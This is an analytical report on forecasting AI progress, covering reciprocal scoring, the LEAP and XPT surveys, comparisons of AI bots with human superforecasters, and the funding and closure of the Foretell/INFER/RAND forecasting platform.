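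The researchers tested the method on 1,284 people recruited through Prolific in June 2021. Each person answered ten questions about outcomes on 30 June, including COVID-19 cases, the weather, share prices and oil prices. For each outcome they gave five estimates, ranging from a low one they thought had a 5% chance of being above the outcome to a high one they thought had a 95% chance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups, each with five prizes of $100, and added a separate group of superforecasters. The table compares accuracy using each person's middle estimate. Lower scores are better, and zero is the control group's average.

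| Group | People | Who won the prizes | Median score | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 423 | Those closest to the outcomes | −0.53 | 41 minutes |
| Reciprocal | 428 | Those closest to the superforecasters | −0.52 | 44 minutes |
| Control | 433 | People drawn at random | −0.34 | 37 minutes |
| Superforecasters | 17 | Those closest to the outcomes | −0.87 | 135 minutes |

The reciprocal group did almost exactly as well as the group rewarded for real accuracy, and both clearly beat the control group, which received random prizes. Given the sample sizes, though, accuracy prizes could have had a true advantage of roughly 0.15 over the reciprocal method, which is most of the 0.19 by which they beat random prizes. On a second measure, which used all five numbers, the accuracy group did better than the reciprocal group (−0.61 versus −0.51, where lower is better), and the difference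 was statistically significant. The control group was well behind both at −0.32.

A bigger limitation is that the participants were trying to match superforecasters who were themselves competing to predict real outcomes, and everyone knew the answers would arrive within a month. On a question about 2100, each group would be predicting the answers of another group that faced no such test. The mathematical model behind the method doesn't address this problem, because it assumes that each forecaster's information is, on average, centred on the truth, which rules out a bias that everyone shares.

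The researchers' other study shows the effect such a bias can have. In August 2020 they recruited two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters to estimate American deaths from COVID-19 with and without different government policies. The teams worked separately for two weeks, and the researchers paid each person based on how close they came to the other team's median. The teams ranked the policies very similarly by how many lives each would save in 2020, with a correlation of 0.83.

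But the teams agreed on death tolls that were much too low. Their combined median for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the official count was almost 379,000. Their median for 2021 was about 110,000, but the official count had already reached almost 317,000 by the end of September. The teams had drawn on published models and the same news, so their agreement was weak evidence that they were right. Some of the policy rankings fit later research better. For example, the teams expected a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people to do little, and a European study also found that limits on large gatherings had relatively little effect.

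Reciprocal scoring also gives people a direct reason to hide disagreement. A forecaster who thinks the other group is too optimistic earns more by matching its forecast. In an anonymous survey after the COVID-19 study, seven of 19 participants said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, although the average difference between the two was only about 15%.

Private information causes a similar problem. A forecaster who finds an important article that the other team won't see gets no reward for using it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the article independently, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But people who read the same websites tend to miss the same things, and all 50 may be unaware of an unreleased result inside an AI company.

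Friends on opposite teams could also agree on their answers in advance. The researchers suggest keeping team membership anonymous and using more than two teams. Adding some ordinary questions with known resolution dates would also help, as long as participants couldn't tell which questions determined their pay.

### Questions that a panel will settle later

To resolve an *intersubjective question*, an organiser asks a group of people what they think when the time comes. Such questions are useful for ideas that have no agreed measurement. The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP panelists for the probability that, before 2100, more than half the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The definition required a commercially available system that outperforms highly skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.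 The median expert gave an 80% chance. If it happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

Resolving a question by a panel's vote removes arguments about the resolution, but the organiser still has to wait for the vote. It also rewards people for predicting the panel's opinion, so if the panel comes to believe something false, the people who predicted that belief get the best scores.

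The result of a panel vote can also depend on who is still on the panel. LEAP's plan covers three years from June 2025, so for any vote in 2030 the organisers would have to continue the panel or bring former members back. If sceptics leave faster than enthusiasts, forecasters who want to score well should predict a more enthusiastic verdict. One XPT question depends on a single person, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and will resolve according to whether he affirms by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

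### The dispute over LEAP's three scenarios

LEAP's first survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can automate basic research tasks but rarely solves hard problems. In the rapid one, it outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. The organisers asked panelists to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for what had happened. Experts gave an average of 23% for rapid and 28% for slow, which leaves 49% for moderate.

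Murphy and colleagues originally reported this as a 23% chance that the world would most closely resemble the rapid scenario. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* objects that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. The expert expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't. LEAP scores answers to this question by squared error, so the expert's best answer is the average share:

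0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%.

If LEAP used the absolute error instead, the expert's best answer would be 20%, even though their belief about AI would be the same. People with very different beliefs can also give the same answer. One person might say 50% because they think rapid progress is as likely as not and are sure the panel would recognise it, while another might say 50% because they expect half the panel to choose "rapid" whatever happens.

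It is also unclear which question people thought they were answering. The descriptions were three and a half pages long and did not repeat the question at the end, and one superforecaster later admitted that he had misread it. If others gave their own probability of rapid progress instead, the original report may have described their views correctly by accident, but nobody can now separate them from the people who answered the question as written.

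The institute corrected its report in three places. It now says that the average expert expects 23% of LEAP panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Its researchers defended asking about panelists' votes because votes can be counted, while people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. They also pointed out that the report's main findings rest on several pieces of evidence. The critic accepted this, but replied that only a few of the 18 questions concerned AI progress in general, and that many readers cared most about the scenario question.

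Both sides have a point, and the critic's proposal solves most of the problem. LEAP could ask each person directly for the probability of each scenario, which would show what they believe, even though the answers could never be scored objectively. To get answers it could score, it could then ask which scenario the panel is most likely to choose, and what share of the panel would choose "rapid" if progress really were rapid.

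A comment below the post also objects that the slow scenario already includes a lot of progress. In that scenario, household robots can load and unload a dishwasher in some modern homes by the end of 2030. Metaculus put the median date for a reliable household robot in mid-2032, though its question had stricter conditions. Someone who expected almost no progress would still have to treat "slow" as the best match, so the 28% shouldn't be read as support for everything in that description.

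### Prizes for written reasoning

Judges can read an argument the day it is submitted, even if the forecast concerns the next century. The XPT's design made use of this. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, it ran in four stages over four months and encouraged participants both to forecast accurately and to write persuasive explanations that improved others' accuracy.

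Prizes for reasoning reward people for finding evidence and explaining it clearly. They also give officials something to examine besides a number. A judge can check whether the facts are right and whether the writer has considered comparable cases, but not whether a conclusion about 2040 is true. If most judges think AI progress is about to stall, a polished argument for a stall will probably beat a clumsy one against it, and other forecasters will learn to write what the judges like.

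Organisers can reduce this risk by having people with opposing views judge each argument. They could also test whether an argument improves forecasts by showing it to a random half of a group before everyone answers a related question that resolves within months. If the people who read it forecast more accurately than the rest, its author would get a bonus. The bonus would then depend on events instead of the judges' opinions, though the test would not assess the parts of the argument that concern the distant future.

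### Does a good record carry over to AI?

All these methods rely partly on people who have forecast well before, often on geopolitics. The XPT provides a direct test, because 38 of its 172 questions have now resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned in 2022 to the AI results that occurred.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
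|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Experts were less surprised than superforecasters by all four results, but both groups underestimated progress. The errors aren't independent, since faster AI progress in general would raise all four results. Still, they show how reciprocal scoring could have made the forecasts worse. If participants had been scored on matching the superforecasters, someone who thought the Olympiad result had a 30% chance would have scored best by reporting close to 2%.

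Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, so the mistake did not extend to technology in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. The superforecasters were closer this time, but they may simply expect less change than experts do, which would make them more accurate when a technology falls short of expectations and less accurate when it advances quickly.

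Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both were much better than a sample of educated members of the public, so forecasting skill was of some use. But individuals in neither group beat simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which favoured such rules. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy substantially, but not enough to beat the rule that extended the trend.

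The institute found that the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of risks by 2100 were all close to zero, so the results also don't help an official decide whom to believe about catastrophe.

Skill at forecasting AI capabilities may not carry over to other questions about AI. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews a 2021 essay in which Daniel Kokotajlo predicted what AI would look like in 2026. Kokotajlo correctly expected chatbots to develop into agents and training runs to become far more expensive. He also expected the internet to split into separate ideological networks and AI persuasion to shift people's political views, but neither happened as predicted. His later scenario, *AI 2027*, has been roughly right about technology but was wrong that China would centralise its AI companies by mid-2026. One forecaster's record proves little,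 but extending a trend line is less useful for predicting what a government will do than for predicting AI capabilities.

### LEAP's 2025 forecasts and events since

LEAP's forecasts have quickly become outdated. The table compares the median expert's answers from 2025 with what has happened. FrontierMath is a set of problems that might each take a mathematics PhD student several days. LiveCodeBench Pro tests difficult programming.

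| Question | Median expert in 2025 | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves or substantially helps to solve a Millennium Prize Problem | 60% chance by 2040 | Happened in 2026 |
| Best score on FrontierMath | 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| US work hours assisted by generative AI | 18% in 2030 | 5.7% at the end of 2025 |

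The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous problems in mathematics, and people had solved only one of them by 2025. Todd reports that in September 2026 AI solved another, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow.

A 60% forecast is not wrong just because the event happened, but the event came surprisingly soon. At a constant yearly rate, a 60% chance over 15 years implies only about 6% in the first year. Other forecasters were no closer. Alexander writes that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of these problems that year. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for such a result was about 2054.

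The programming forecasts went out of date almost immediately. LEAP collected them between 20 November and 20 December 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Soon after the survey closed, the institute reported that a new OpenAI model had scored 33%, the score the median expert had forecast for five years later. Todd gives a higher figure, 53%, for the end of 2025. The OpenAI model attempted only 15 problems, so each one it solved added almost seven points to its score. Even so, LEAP's forecasts were far too low by either figure.

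The forecasts for AI at work look better. AI's share of work hours would have to grow by about 26% a year from the end of 2025 to reach 18% in 2030, which is plausible. Most panelists had expected a share of only 4% by the end of 2025, but the organisers had shown them a starting figure of 2% for 2024. Researchers later revised their estimates, and Murphy and colleagues now start from about 4.1%. The panelists' apparent underestimate therefore came partly from the low starting figure.

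Some people overestimated AI progress. Todd finds that leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and that events had moved 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*. Todd, a LEAP panelist, forecast FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench scores that were higher than most but still much too low. He says his forecasts improved after he stopped assuming that the faster progress since 2024 would slow down again. If he is right, some of the skill is specific to AI and people can learn it fairly quickly.

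### Keeping people on their record

The institute plans to identify LEAP's most accurate forecasters and see what they believe about other topics. This is worth doing, but the top scorers on the questions resolved so far could easily be optimists rather than people with good judgment.

Questions with a distant deadline create the clearest bias. If the organisers ask whether something will happen by 2040, the question can resolve "yes" in 2026 but can't resolve "no" until 2040. Suppose there are 100 such questions, and half the events will eventually happen. One person answers 95% to everything and another answers 50%. On the first five events to occur, their Brier scores are 0.0025 and 0.25, so the first person appears much more accurate. Once all 100 questions have resolved, that person's average is about 0.45, and the other's is still 0.25.

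LEAP should therefore choose its best forecasters using questions with a fixed, near date, such as a test score at the end of 2026, where guesses can be too high as well as too low. Even then, it may have less evidence than it seems. A person who expects fast progress will tend to do well on every benchmark in a good year for AI. If the errors on 20 questions have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, their average is about as informative as

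20 / (1 + 19 × 0.5) ≈ 1.9 independent questions.

That is far short of the 100 or so needed to tell skill from luck. *The forecasting proficiency test* suggests finding capable people more quickly with intersubjective measures such as proxy scoring, which compares a forecast with a stand-in for the outcome. This shortcut is risky for AI. If the stand-in had been the superforecasters' consensus in 2022, anyone who foresaw the Olympiad result would have scored worse for it.

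An organiser can guard against these errors by keeping separate records for AI capabilities, economic effects and politics, and by testing the chosen forecasters on new questions before giving them extra weight. People who did badly on geopolitics but well on AI are worth inviting to stay, as are those who were too cautious about test scores but right about jobs.

If LEAP kept only the people who did best in 2025 and 2026, its forecasts would probably shift immediately towards faster progress, even though nobody had changed their mind. The institute could instead pay its best AI forecasters for extra surveys and publish their median beside the full panel's. It also has good reason to stay in touch with former XPT participants, including those with poor scores. The next large set of XPT questions resolves in 2030 and will show whether people who forecast well over eight years hold different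 views about the rest of the century.

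## Dividing the work between people and AI forecasters

AI systems now forecast short-range events about as accurately as the best people, and far more cheaply. An organiser therefore has to decide which questions still need human forecasters, and how to stop those forecasters from copying an AI system's forecasts.

### Three comparisons of people and AI

Metaculus runs the most direct comparison, because both sides answer the same questions at nearly the same time. In spring 2026, Metaculus put 297 scored questions to 173 AI forecasting bots and a random third of them to ten of its Pro Forecasters. Subjects ranged from petrol prices to whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing, and every question resolved by the end of May. The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. The bots answered in the last 90 minutes and could not see the Pros' numbers.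 Metaculus chose the ten best bots by their results on the other questions, then compared the two teams' combined forecasts:

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability for the actual outcome / Pros' probability for it).

A score of zero means the bots and the Pros tied. On a yes-or-no question, the bots would score −20 if, for example, they gave the actual outcome a 57% probability and the Pros gave it 70%. Wilson lists the average score for every round so far.

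| Round | Bots' average score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is tiny but imprecisely measured. Wilson's p-value of 0.935 implies a standard error of about three points, so the Pros could be anywhere from six points better than the bots to six points worse. Individual Pros also kept an edge over individual bots, taking the top four places and six of the top ten in summer, down from nine of the top ten in spring. Those rankings use total scores, which penalises bots that miss questions. One bot came 15th in spring after answering only 71 of the 99 shared questions, although its average score was the fifth best in the top 20.

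The Metaculus Cup is an open contest of about fifty short-range questions a season. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and an AI system from the company Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. AI systems held the top two places when the summer Cup ended in September, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) compares such results to exhibition matches, even though he works with Preseen. With so few questions, luck strongly affects who comes first.

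ForecastBench, the benchmark that tested 39 superforecasters in 2024, covers more questions but compares people and AI less directly. Some of its questions come from data series, such as share prices. Others, called market questions, come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several AI systems were statistically tied with superforecasters by July 2026. One of them, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

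Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives later scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI systems and 62.8 for ordinary people. A perfect forecaster would score 100, and someone who always answered 50% would score 50. A score of 68.9 is equivalent to giving 68.9% to everything that happened, which is a Brier score of 0.097. The AI score is only 0.0006 worse. In October 2025 the gap was 0.020, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*

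However, the newest AI systems and the superforecasters have not answered any of the same questions. The institute adjusts for difficulty but warns that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. An error of 0.001 would be enough to reverse their order. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* also objects that many questions reward access to data more than judgement, and that developers get repeated attempts. If 20 systems each had an independent 10% chance of passing the superforecasters by luck, there would be an 88% chance that at least one did. Luck is a weaker explanation for the 17 entries that ranked above superforecasters on data questions in July, though three of those came from one developer.

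The company, which sells human forecasts, argues in *Not So Fast* that an AI system that anchors its forecasts to market prices will change them whenever prices change. On ForecastBench's market questions, much of such a system's accuracy would come from the people who traded.

### What bots do to a volunteer pool

A volunteer who forecasts for a ranking may now be competing with software. On Metaculus, strong bots lower a person's Peer score even if that person forecasts as well as before. For example, someone who gives 70% to an event that happens scores 15 points if everyone else gives 60%, but only four if bots that give 75% replace half of the others.

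Bots can also take much of the prize money if the rules let them claim it. On 20 August, the top five in the summer Cup were a bot with 661 points, two people with 621 and 588, and two more bots with 557 and 533. If only these five had shared a prize in proportion to their squared scores, the bots would have received 59% of it.

Some volunteers may prefer building bots to forecasting themselves. Metaculus's spring bot tournament offered $50,000 in prizes, while its autumn Cup offers $5,000, plus $2,500 if the community's forecast beats a guest forecaster (Metaculus, 2026). Hobbyists, the sort of people a volunteer platform relies on, made seven of the ten best bots in the spring tournament.

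So far there is no sign that people are leaving. The Cup had 551 entrants in summer 2025, 539 in the autumn and 1,130 in spring 2026. But only 51, 42 and 54 of them answered more than three-quarters of the questions, so nearly all the growth came from less active entrants. The figures also end before AI systems took the top two places, and discouraged members may take a season or two to leave.

There is less evidence on how much forecasters use AI. De Neufville writes that top forecasters already use it to find information and supplement their own analysis. Astral Codex Ten reports that a few top superforecasters were no longer confident of beating AI forecasters. Neither source gives a count, and looking up a fact with an AI system is very different from submitting the system's probability as one's own.

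### Why copied forecasts add so little

Averaging removes only the errors that differ from person to person. Suppose *n* people's errors average out to zero, each with a standard deviation of σ, and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ. The variance of the error in their mean is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*).

Only the second term shrinks as the pool grows. The table shows the typical error of the mean, in percentage points, when each person's typical error is 20 points.

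| Correlation between errors | 10 people | 100 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | 8.7 | 6.6 | 6.4 |
| 0.5 | 14.8 | 14.2 | 14.1 |

With a correlation of 0.5, a hundred people are worth about two independent ones, and recruiting another 900 achieves almost nothing.

Copying an AI forecast can make the aggregate worse even if it makes every copier more accurate. Take the pool of 100 people whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 and whose mean has a typical error of 6.6 points. Suppose an AI system has a typical error of 15 points, unrelated to theirs. If 40 people replace their own forecasts with the AI system's, their individual errors fall from 20 points to 15, but the error of the pool's mean rises to 7.2 because the AI forecast now has too much weight, at 40%. If everyone had forecast independently and the organiser had added the AI forecast once, with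 a weight of 16%, the error would have fallen to 6.0.

A much more accurate AI system would deserve more weight, and forecasters who copied it could improve the aggregate. The organiser should still choose that weight deliberately.

AI forecasters probably also share many errors with one another. In the spring tournament, the ten best non-Metaculus bots whose makers answered a survey all used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or a later model in that series, and nine used GPT-5.4. Metaculus found that the best bot in that tournament scored −4.51 against the Pros, while teams of two to ten bots all scored around −2. Larger teams did worse, and in summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. The largest teams did worse mainly because they included more weak bots. Weak bots could also explain why teams of ten did no better than teams of two, but so could shared errors.

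### The case for relying on AI

Alexander argues that AI removes the main inconvenience of expert forecasting, which is having to assemble a team or hope that a public platform already includes the right question. He estimates that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind specialised forecasting systems. If so, most government offices could soon get a good short-range forecast from software they already use.

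AI systems can also do research that few volunteers would attempt. De Neufville estimates that a model can do in half an hour what would take him a week. For Cup questions, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic and monitored Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans. An official can ask an AI system why its forecast is 30% and what would raise it to 60%, then ask again the next day at little extra cost.

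Using AI forecasters also reduces an organiser's exposure to attrition. But a developer may replace the underlying model, which can shift a published forecast just as turnover among human forecasters does. When this happens, the organiser should run the old and new versions on the same questions on the same day and publish the difference, which is the equivalent of a matched panel.

Cheap AI forecasts weaken the case for paying a thousand people to answer routine questions about next quarter. They are much less able to replace a survey like LEAP, which exists partly to find out what AI experts believe. An AI system's estimate of the experts' median answer would not substitute for asking them.

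### What people can still add

Existing comparisons mostly cover questions that resolve within months and ask only whether something will happen. Officials often need a *conditional forecast*, such as the chance of a serious AI accident if a licensing law passes and the chance if it doesn't. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year ago and found that they did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Experts he consulted in November thought AI still trailed top superforecasters on conditional questions.

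Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show what a law would cause. A government might pass the law because accidents were already rising. Accidents would then be more common where the law existed. The institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game, to test how AI handles this distinction between correlation and causation. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and observe the result, which they can't do with a country.

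People also do much of the work that comes before a forecast, such as choosing and wording questions. Good Judgment points out that ForecastBench doesn't measure this skill. Even professionals find it difficult. Metaculus, for example, had to annul 30 of the 327 questions in its spring bot tournament. People inside government or an AI company may also know things that no model can look up, which helps if they are free to use them.

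Harford adds that experts and decision-makers learn from working through a forecast together, and lose that benefit if they only read the answer. He cites research by Tetlock, Mellers and Hal Arkes that found taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. These benefits are a good reason to involve some officials in forecasting, but they don't justify a large paid pool of forecasters who never meet those officials.

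Responsibility for a decision is separate from accuracy. At the Harvard session in June, the former US homeland security official Juliette Kayyem accepted predictive tools up to the point of decision but wanted a person to remain responsible for acting on them (Harvard Kennedy School). An official can rely on an AI forecast and still meet that requirement, provided they understand the forecast well enough to reject it.

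Forecasts about AI itself create a conflict of interest. A company could use its own model to forecast when that model's successors will need stronger safeguards, and outside forecasters using the same model would repeat any bias it had. Human forecasters offer some independence, but not much if they consult the same systems. Independence doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since people have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

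A human team can be worth keeping even if it is less accurate than an AI system. Suppose the AI system's typical error is 15 points, the human team's is 20, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3. The best weighted average gives the human forecast about 30% of the weight and has a typical error of 13.6 points. The human forecast stops helping once the correlation reaches 15/20, or 0.75, so in this example, people who copied the AI system would remove the main reason for paying them.

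The best experimental evidence for combining human and machine forecasts predates language models. In the 2019 Hybrid Forecasting Competition, Benjamin and colleagues randomly assigned people to see historical data either alone or with a statistical model's forecast. Skilled forecasters did better when they could see the model's forecast. Adding machine forecasts to the aggregate also improved its accuracy. But the models were fairly simple and covered only 177 of the 398 questions, so people had plenty to contribute. A person who adjusts a much stronger AI forecast today could easily make it worse.

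### Options for organisers

The easiest change is to give people and bots separate leaderboards and prizes, so that volunteers can again see how they compare with other people. People could still submit an AI system's answer under their own name, so cash prizes on the human leaderboard may reward those who best hide their copying.

With each forecast, the organiser could ask members whether they didn't use AI, used it for research, or used it to produce the probability itself. Members have little reason to answer honestly if they lose a prize for saying that AI produced the probability. The organiser could promise that answers won't affect rank or pay, and use them only to count copied forecasts once instead of many times.

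Organisers learn more by asking each member for two forecasts. Members first submit a probability alone, then see the AI forecast and may revise. The organiser publishes the average of the first answers as the human forecast and scores both answers so that members take each seriously. Once enough questions resolve, the organiser can check whether members become more accurate after seeing the AI forecast and whether their final answers are more accurate than the AI's. Members can still consult a model before their first answer, but the platform won't have shown everyone the same number.

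People can also review AI forecasts instead of producing their own. De Neufville notes that AI systems sometimes fail to read web pages, misapply probability or become too confident in their reasoning. Reviewers could concentrate on questions where several AI systems disagree or where the exact wording matters. Benjamin and colleagues' platform similarly steered people towards neglected questions and hid overly popular ones. To check whether reviewers improve the forecasts, the organiser should keep each original AI forecast and score it alongside the edited one.

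A small paid group can serve as a benchmark for both the AI systems and the wider pool. It has to answer the same questions as the AI systems at the same time, which would avoid ForecastBench's problem of comparing today's models with people's answers from 2024. Ten people are enough to form a team, but they would need to answer about 330 questions to detect a true gap of two points at two standard errors, assuming the same level of noise as in the spring tournament. If each person spent 20 minutes on each question and earned $56 an hour, as LEAP's superforecasters do, the forecasts would cost about $62,000.

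The organiser can then publish the results separately instead of blending them. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) presents forecasts from experts, the Metaculus community and three AI companies side by side, with the AI systems' reasoning. Bright Line Watch warns that the forecasts have different dates and that experts covered only six of the events. Both details matter to an official comparing the forecasts. If the experts are at 20% and the AI systems at 40%, for example, the AI systems may have answered after important news.

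## Finding funders and decision-makers who use the forecasts

Even a forecasting pool with loyal members and a carefully corrected aggregate will close if nobody funds it, and it will achieve little if nobody acts on its forecasts. The public platform that began as Foretell and ended under RAND's name had large grants and readers in government but still closed.

### From Foretell to RAND

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank, launched Foretell in June 2020. *Introducing Foretell* (2020) described it as a pilot that would connect forecasts of near-term events to policymakers' larger questions, such as what technology and security would look like in 2025. To study the Defense Department's relationship with Silicon Valley, CSET broke the subject into measurable parts and used the crowd's forecasts to help settle disagreements among experts.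 CSET's *Future Indices* similarly linked forecasts to three scenarios for the next five years, which differed partly in how tense US-China relations became.

One of the measurable parts was the number of US job postings that required machine-learning skills. The crowd's median forecast for the third quarter of 2020 was 37,271, about 5% below the actual figure of 39,364. That was a good forecast, but an official would still have had to work out what a few thousand job postings implied for policy.

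In January 2022 Foretell moved to the University of Maryland's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security and became part of a larger programme called INFER. Russell (2022), in *Foretell Now Part of INFER Program Supporting U.S. Government Policymaking*, told members that they could keep their logins and that US government policymakers would now define the questions. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, recommended $7,993,780 over two years for two forecasting platforms.

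INFER found partners in the Defense Department, the State Department and the intelligence agencies. It chose topics with them, including American competitiveness in AI and the global AI race, then split questions about the next decade or more into ones that would resolve sooner. It sent quarterly reports, and alerts when the crowd's forecast shifted sharply. One alert, in November 2022, concerned a predicted fall in China's production of integrated circuits. Readers told INFER they valued the reasoning at least as much as the probabilities.

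INFER also planned to open an internal site for the whole US government in 2023. When the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2024) announced the next change of host, it described a public site and said it aimed to add classified government sites later, so the internal site may never have opened.

RAND took over in February 2024 and relaunched the platform that September. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Forecasting Platform* records that Open Philanthropy gave RAND $3.4 million over two years, which RAND's president, Jason Matheny, chose to spend on the platform. For a study of US export controls, one RAND team asked the crowd whether China could produce advanced lithography tools, the machines that print circuits onto chips. An unnamed government client wanted forecasts on security topics, including China's AI technology.

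| Host | Period | Who asked for the forecasts | Work on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET (Foretell) | June 2020 to January 2022 | CSET's researchers | Demand for AI skills, the Defense Department and Silicon Valley |
| University of Maryland (INFER) | January 2022 to February 2024 | US government policymakers | US competitiveness in AI, the global AI race |
| RAND | February 2024 to 2026 | RAND researchers and the policymakers they support | Chinese lithography and export controls, China's AI technology |

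In its 2024 review, the RAND Forecasting Initiative wrote that the lithography forecasts "will help inform proposed policy actions". Neither that review nor INFER's review of 2022 names a decision that a forecast changed.

Some influence may have come through the forecasters themselves. In RAND's *Forecasting Like a Pro*, Lennart Heim describes joining Foretell as a forecasting ambassador and continuing through both changes of host while he researched the computing power behind AI. He says forecasting showed him how important that computing power was becoming before Nvidia's share price reflected it. A list of decisions that used the forecasts would miss this benefit. But RAND chose to interview him as a successful forecaster, to learn how to recruit and train others, and he might well have reached the same view without the platform.

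### What the moves and the closure cost

Cultivate Labs, the company that built the software, stayed through both moves, so members didn't have to start again on an unfamiliar site. The moves could still change whose forecasts went into the aggregate. From September 2024 RAND's own staff forecast alongside the public, so a shift in the aggregate that autumn could have come from the change in who was forecasting. The lithography team was also comparing the crowd's forecasts with those of RAND analysts, and if some analysts had joined the crowd, the two sets were not fully independent.

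A new host also brings new clients, who want different questions answered. Foretell was meant to describe the world of 2025, but by then a third host was running the platform for clients who hadn't commissioned the original scenarios.

RAND has not published a date or a reason for the closure. In the RAND Forecasting Initiative archive, it says only that the programme "has concluded". The archive covers seven seasons. If there was one a year from 2020, the last would have been in 2026, and the two-year gift would have run out around August of that year. Lack of money is therefore a plausible reason for the closure, but neither RAND nor the funder has said so.

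The archive preserves the leaderboards and 298 scored questions, with the outcome and the history of the crowd's forecast for each. It omits the other 111 questions that the platform published, about 27% of the total, which never received a score. The comments are also missing, and RAND does not list the 183,752 written rationales among the archive's contents. The public record therefore lacks the part that INFER's readers valued at least as much as the numbers. It also lacks the individual forecasts, so outsiders cannot tell whether the crowd's forecast moved because people changed their minds or because different people were forecasting.

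### The end of the Forecasting Fund

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, supported the platform under both its later hosts. On 30 March 2026 it closed its Forecasting Fund, which by one count had made $15.9 million in grants during 2025. It gave no reason in its notice of the closure, but it says it still makes key forecasting grants through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI.

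The change had already affected applicants to Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, which had offered $8–10 million for AI tools that improve forecasting and reasoning. In late February, after applications had closed, Coefficient Giving warned that it would probably fund fewer projects than announced.

Forecasting projects now have to compete for this money with AI safety research and policy work instead of with one another. A panel devoted to AI can justify its funding more easily than a general platform that also covers elections and oil prices. Coefficient Giving's call for proposals said that applicants could strengthen their case with evidence of demand from people who make high-stakes decisions, and that forecasts had to point towards an action. As an example of a forecast that doesn't, it described a candidate's chance of winning rising from 45% to 60%, which has no clear policy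 implication for most people. It added that a record of accuracy is often not enough to convince decision-makers. Organisers of human pools also have to compete with AI systems, which now supply routine forecasts far more cheaply.

### Has forecasting improved any decisions?

The closure added to a public argument about what the money had achieved. In 2026, a former top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, argued that effective altruists should stop funding forecasting. He put their spending at nearly $100 million and said he could find little evidence that it had led to demonstrably better decisions. He pointed out that other charities can count the malaria deaths they have prevented or the hens they have freed from cages. He suspected that donors kept funding forecasting because it is fun and part of their culture, and complained that its supporters start with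 a tool and then look for a problem.

In *AI 2040, forecasting founders, capital allocation, the end of OpenPhilanthropy's forecasting programme*, Sempere (2026) considers the weak connection to real decisions one of the biggest problems that forecasting and prediction markets have had. He discloses that a grant related to his newsletter will not be renewed.

The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, replied that its work had informed AI companies' policies on scaling up their models' capabilities. He said the institute had also advised senior US national security officials and informed research at American and British agencies. Most of the details are confidential, though the institute shares more with its funders. He conceded that the impact of forecasting research was still far from what he had long hoped. He argued that think tanks are a fairer comparison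 than malaria charities, because the influence of think tanks is also diffuse and hard to measure.

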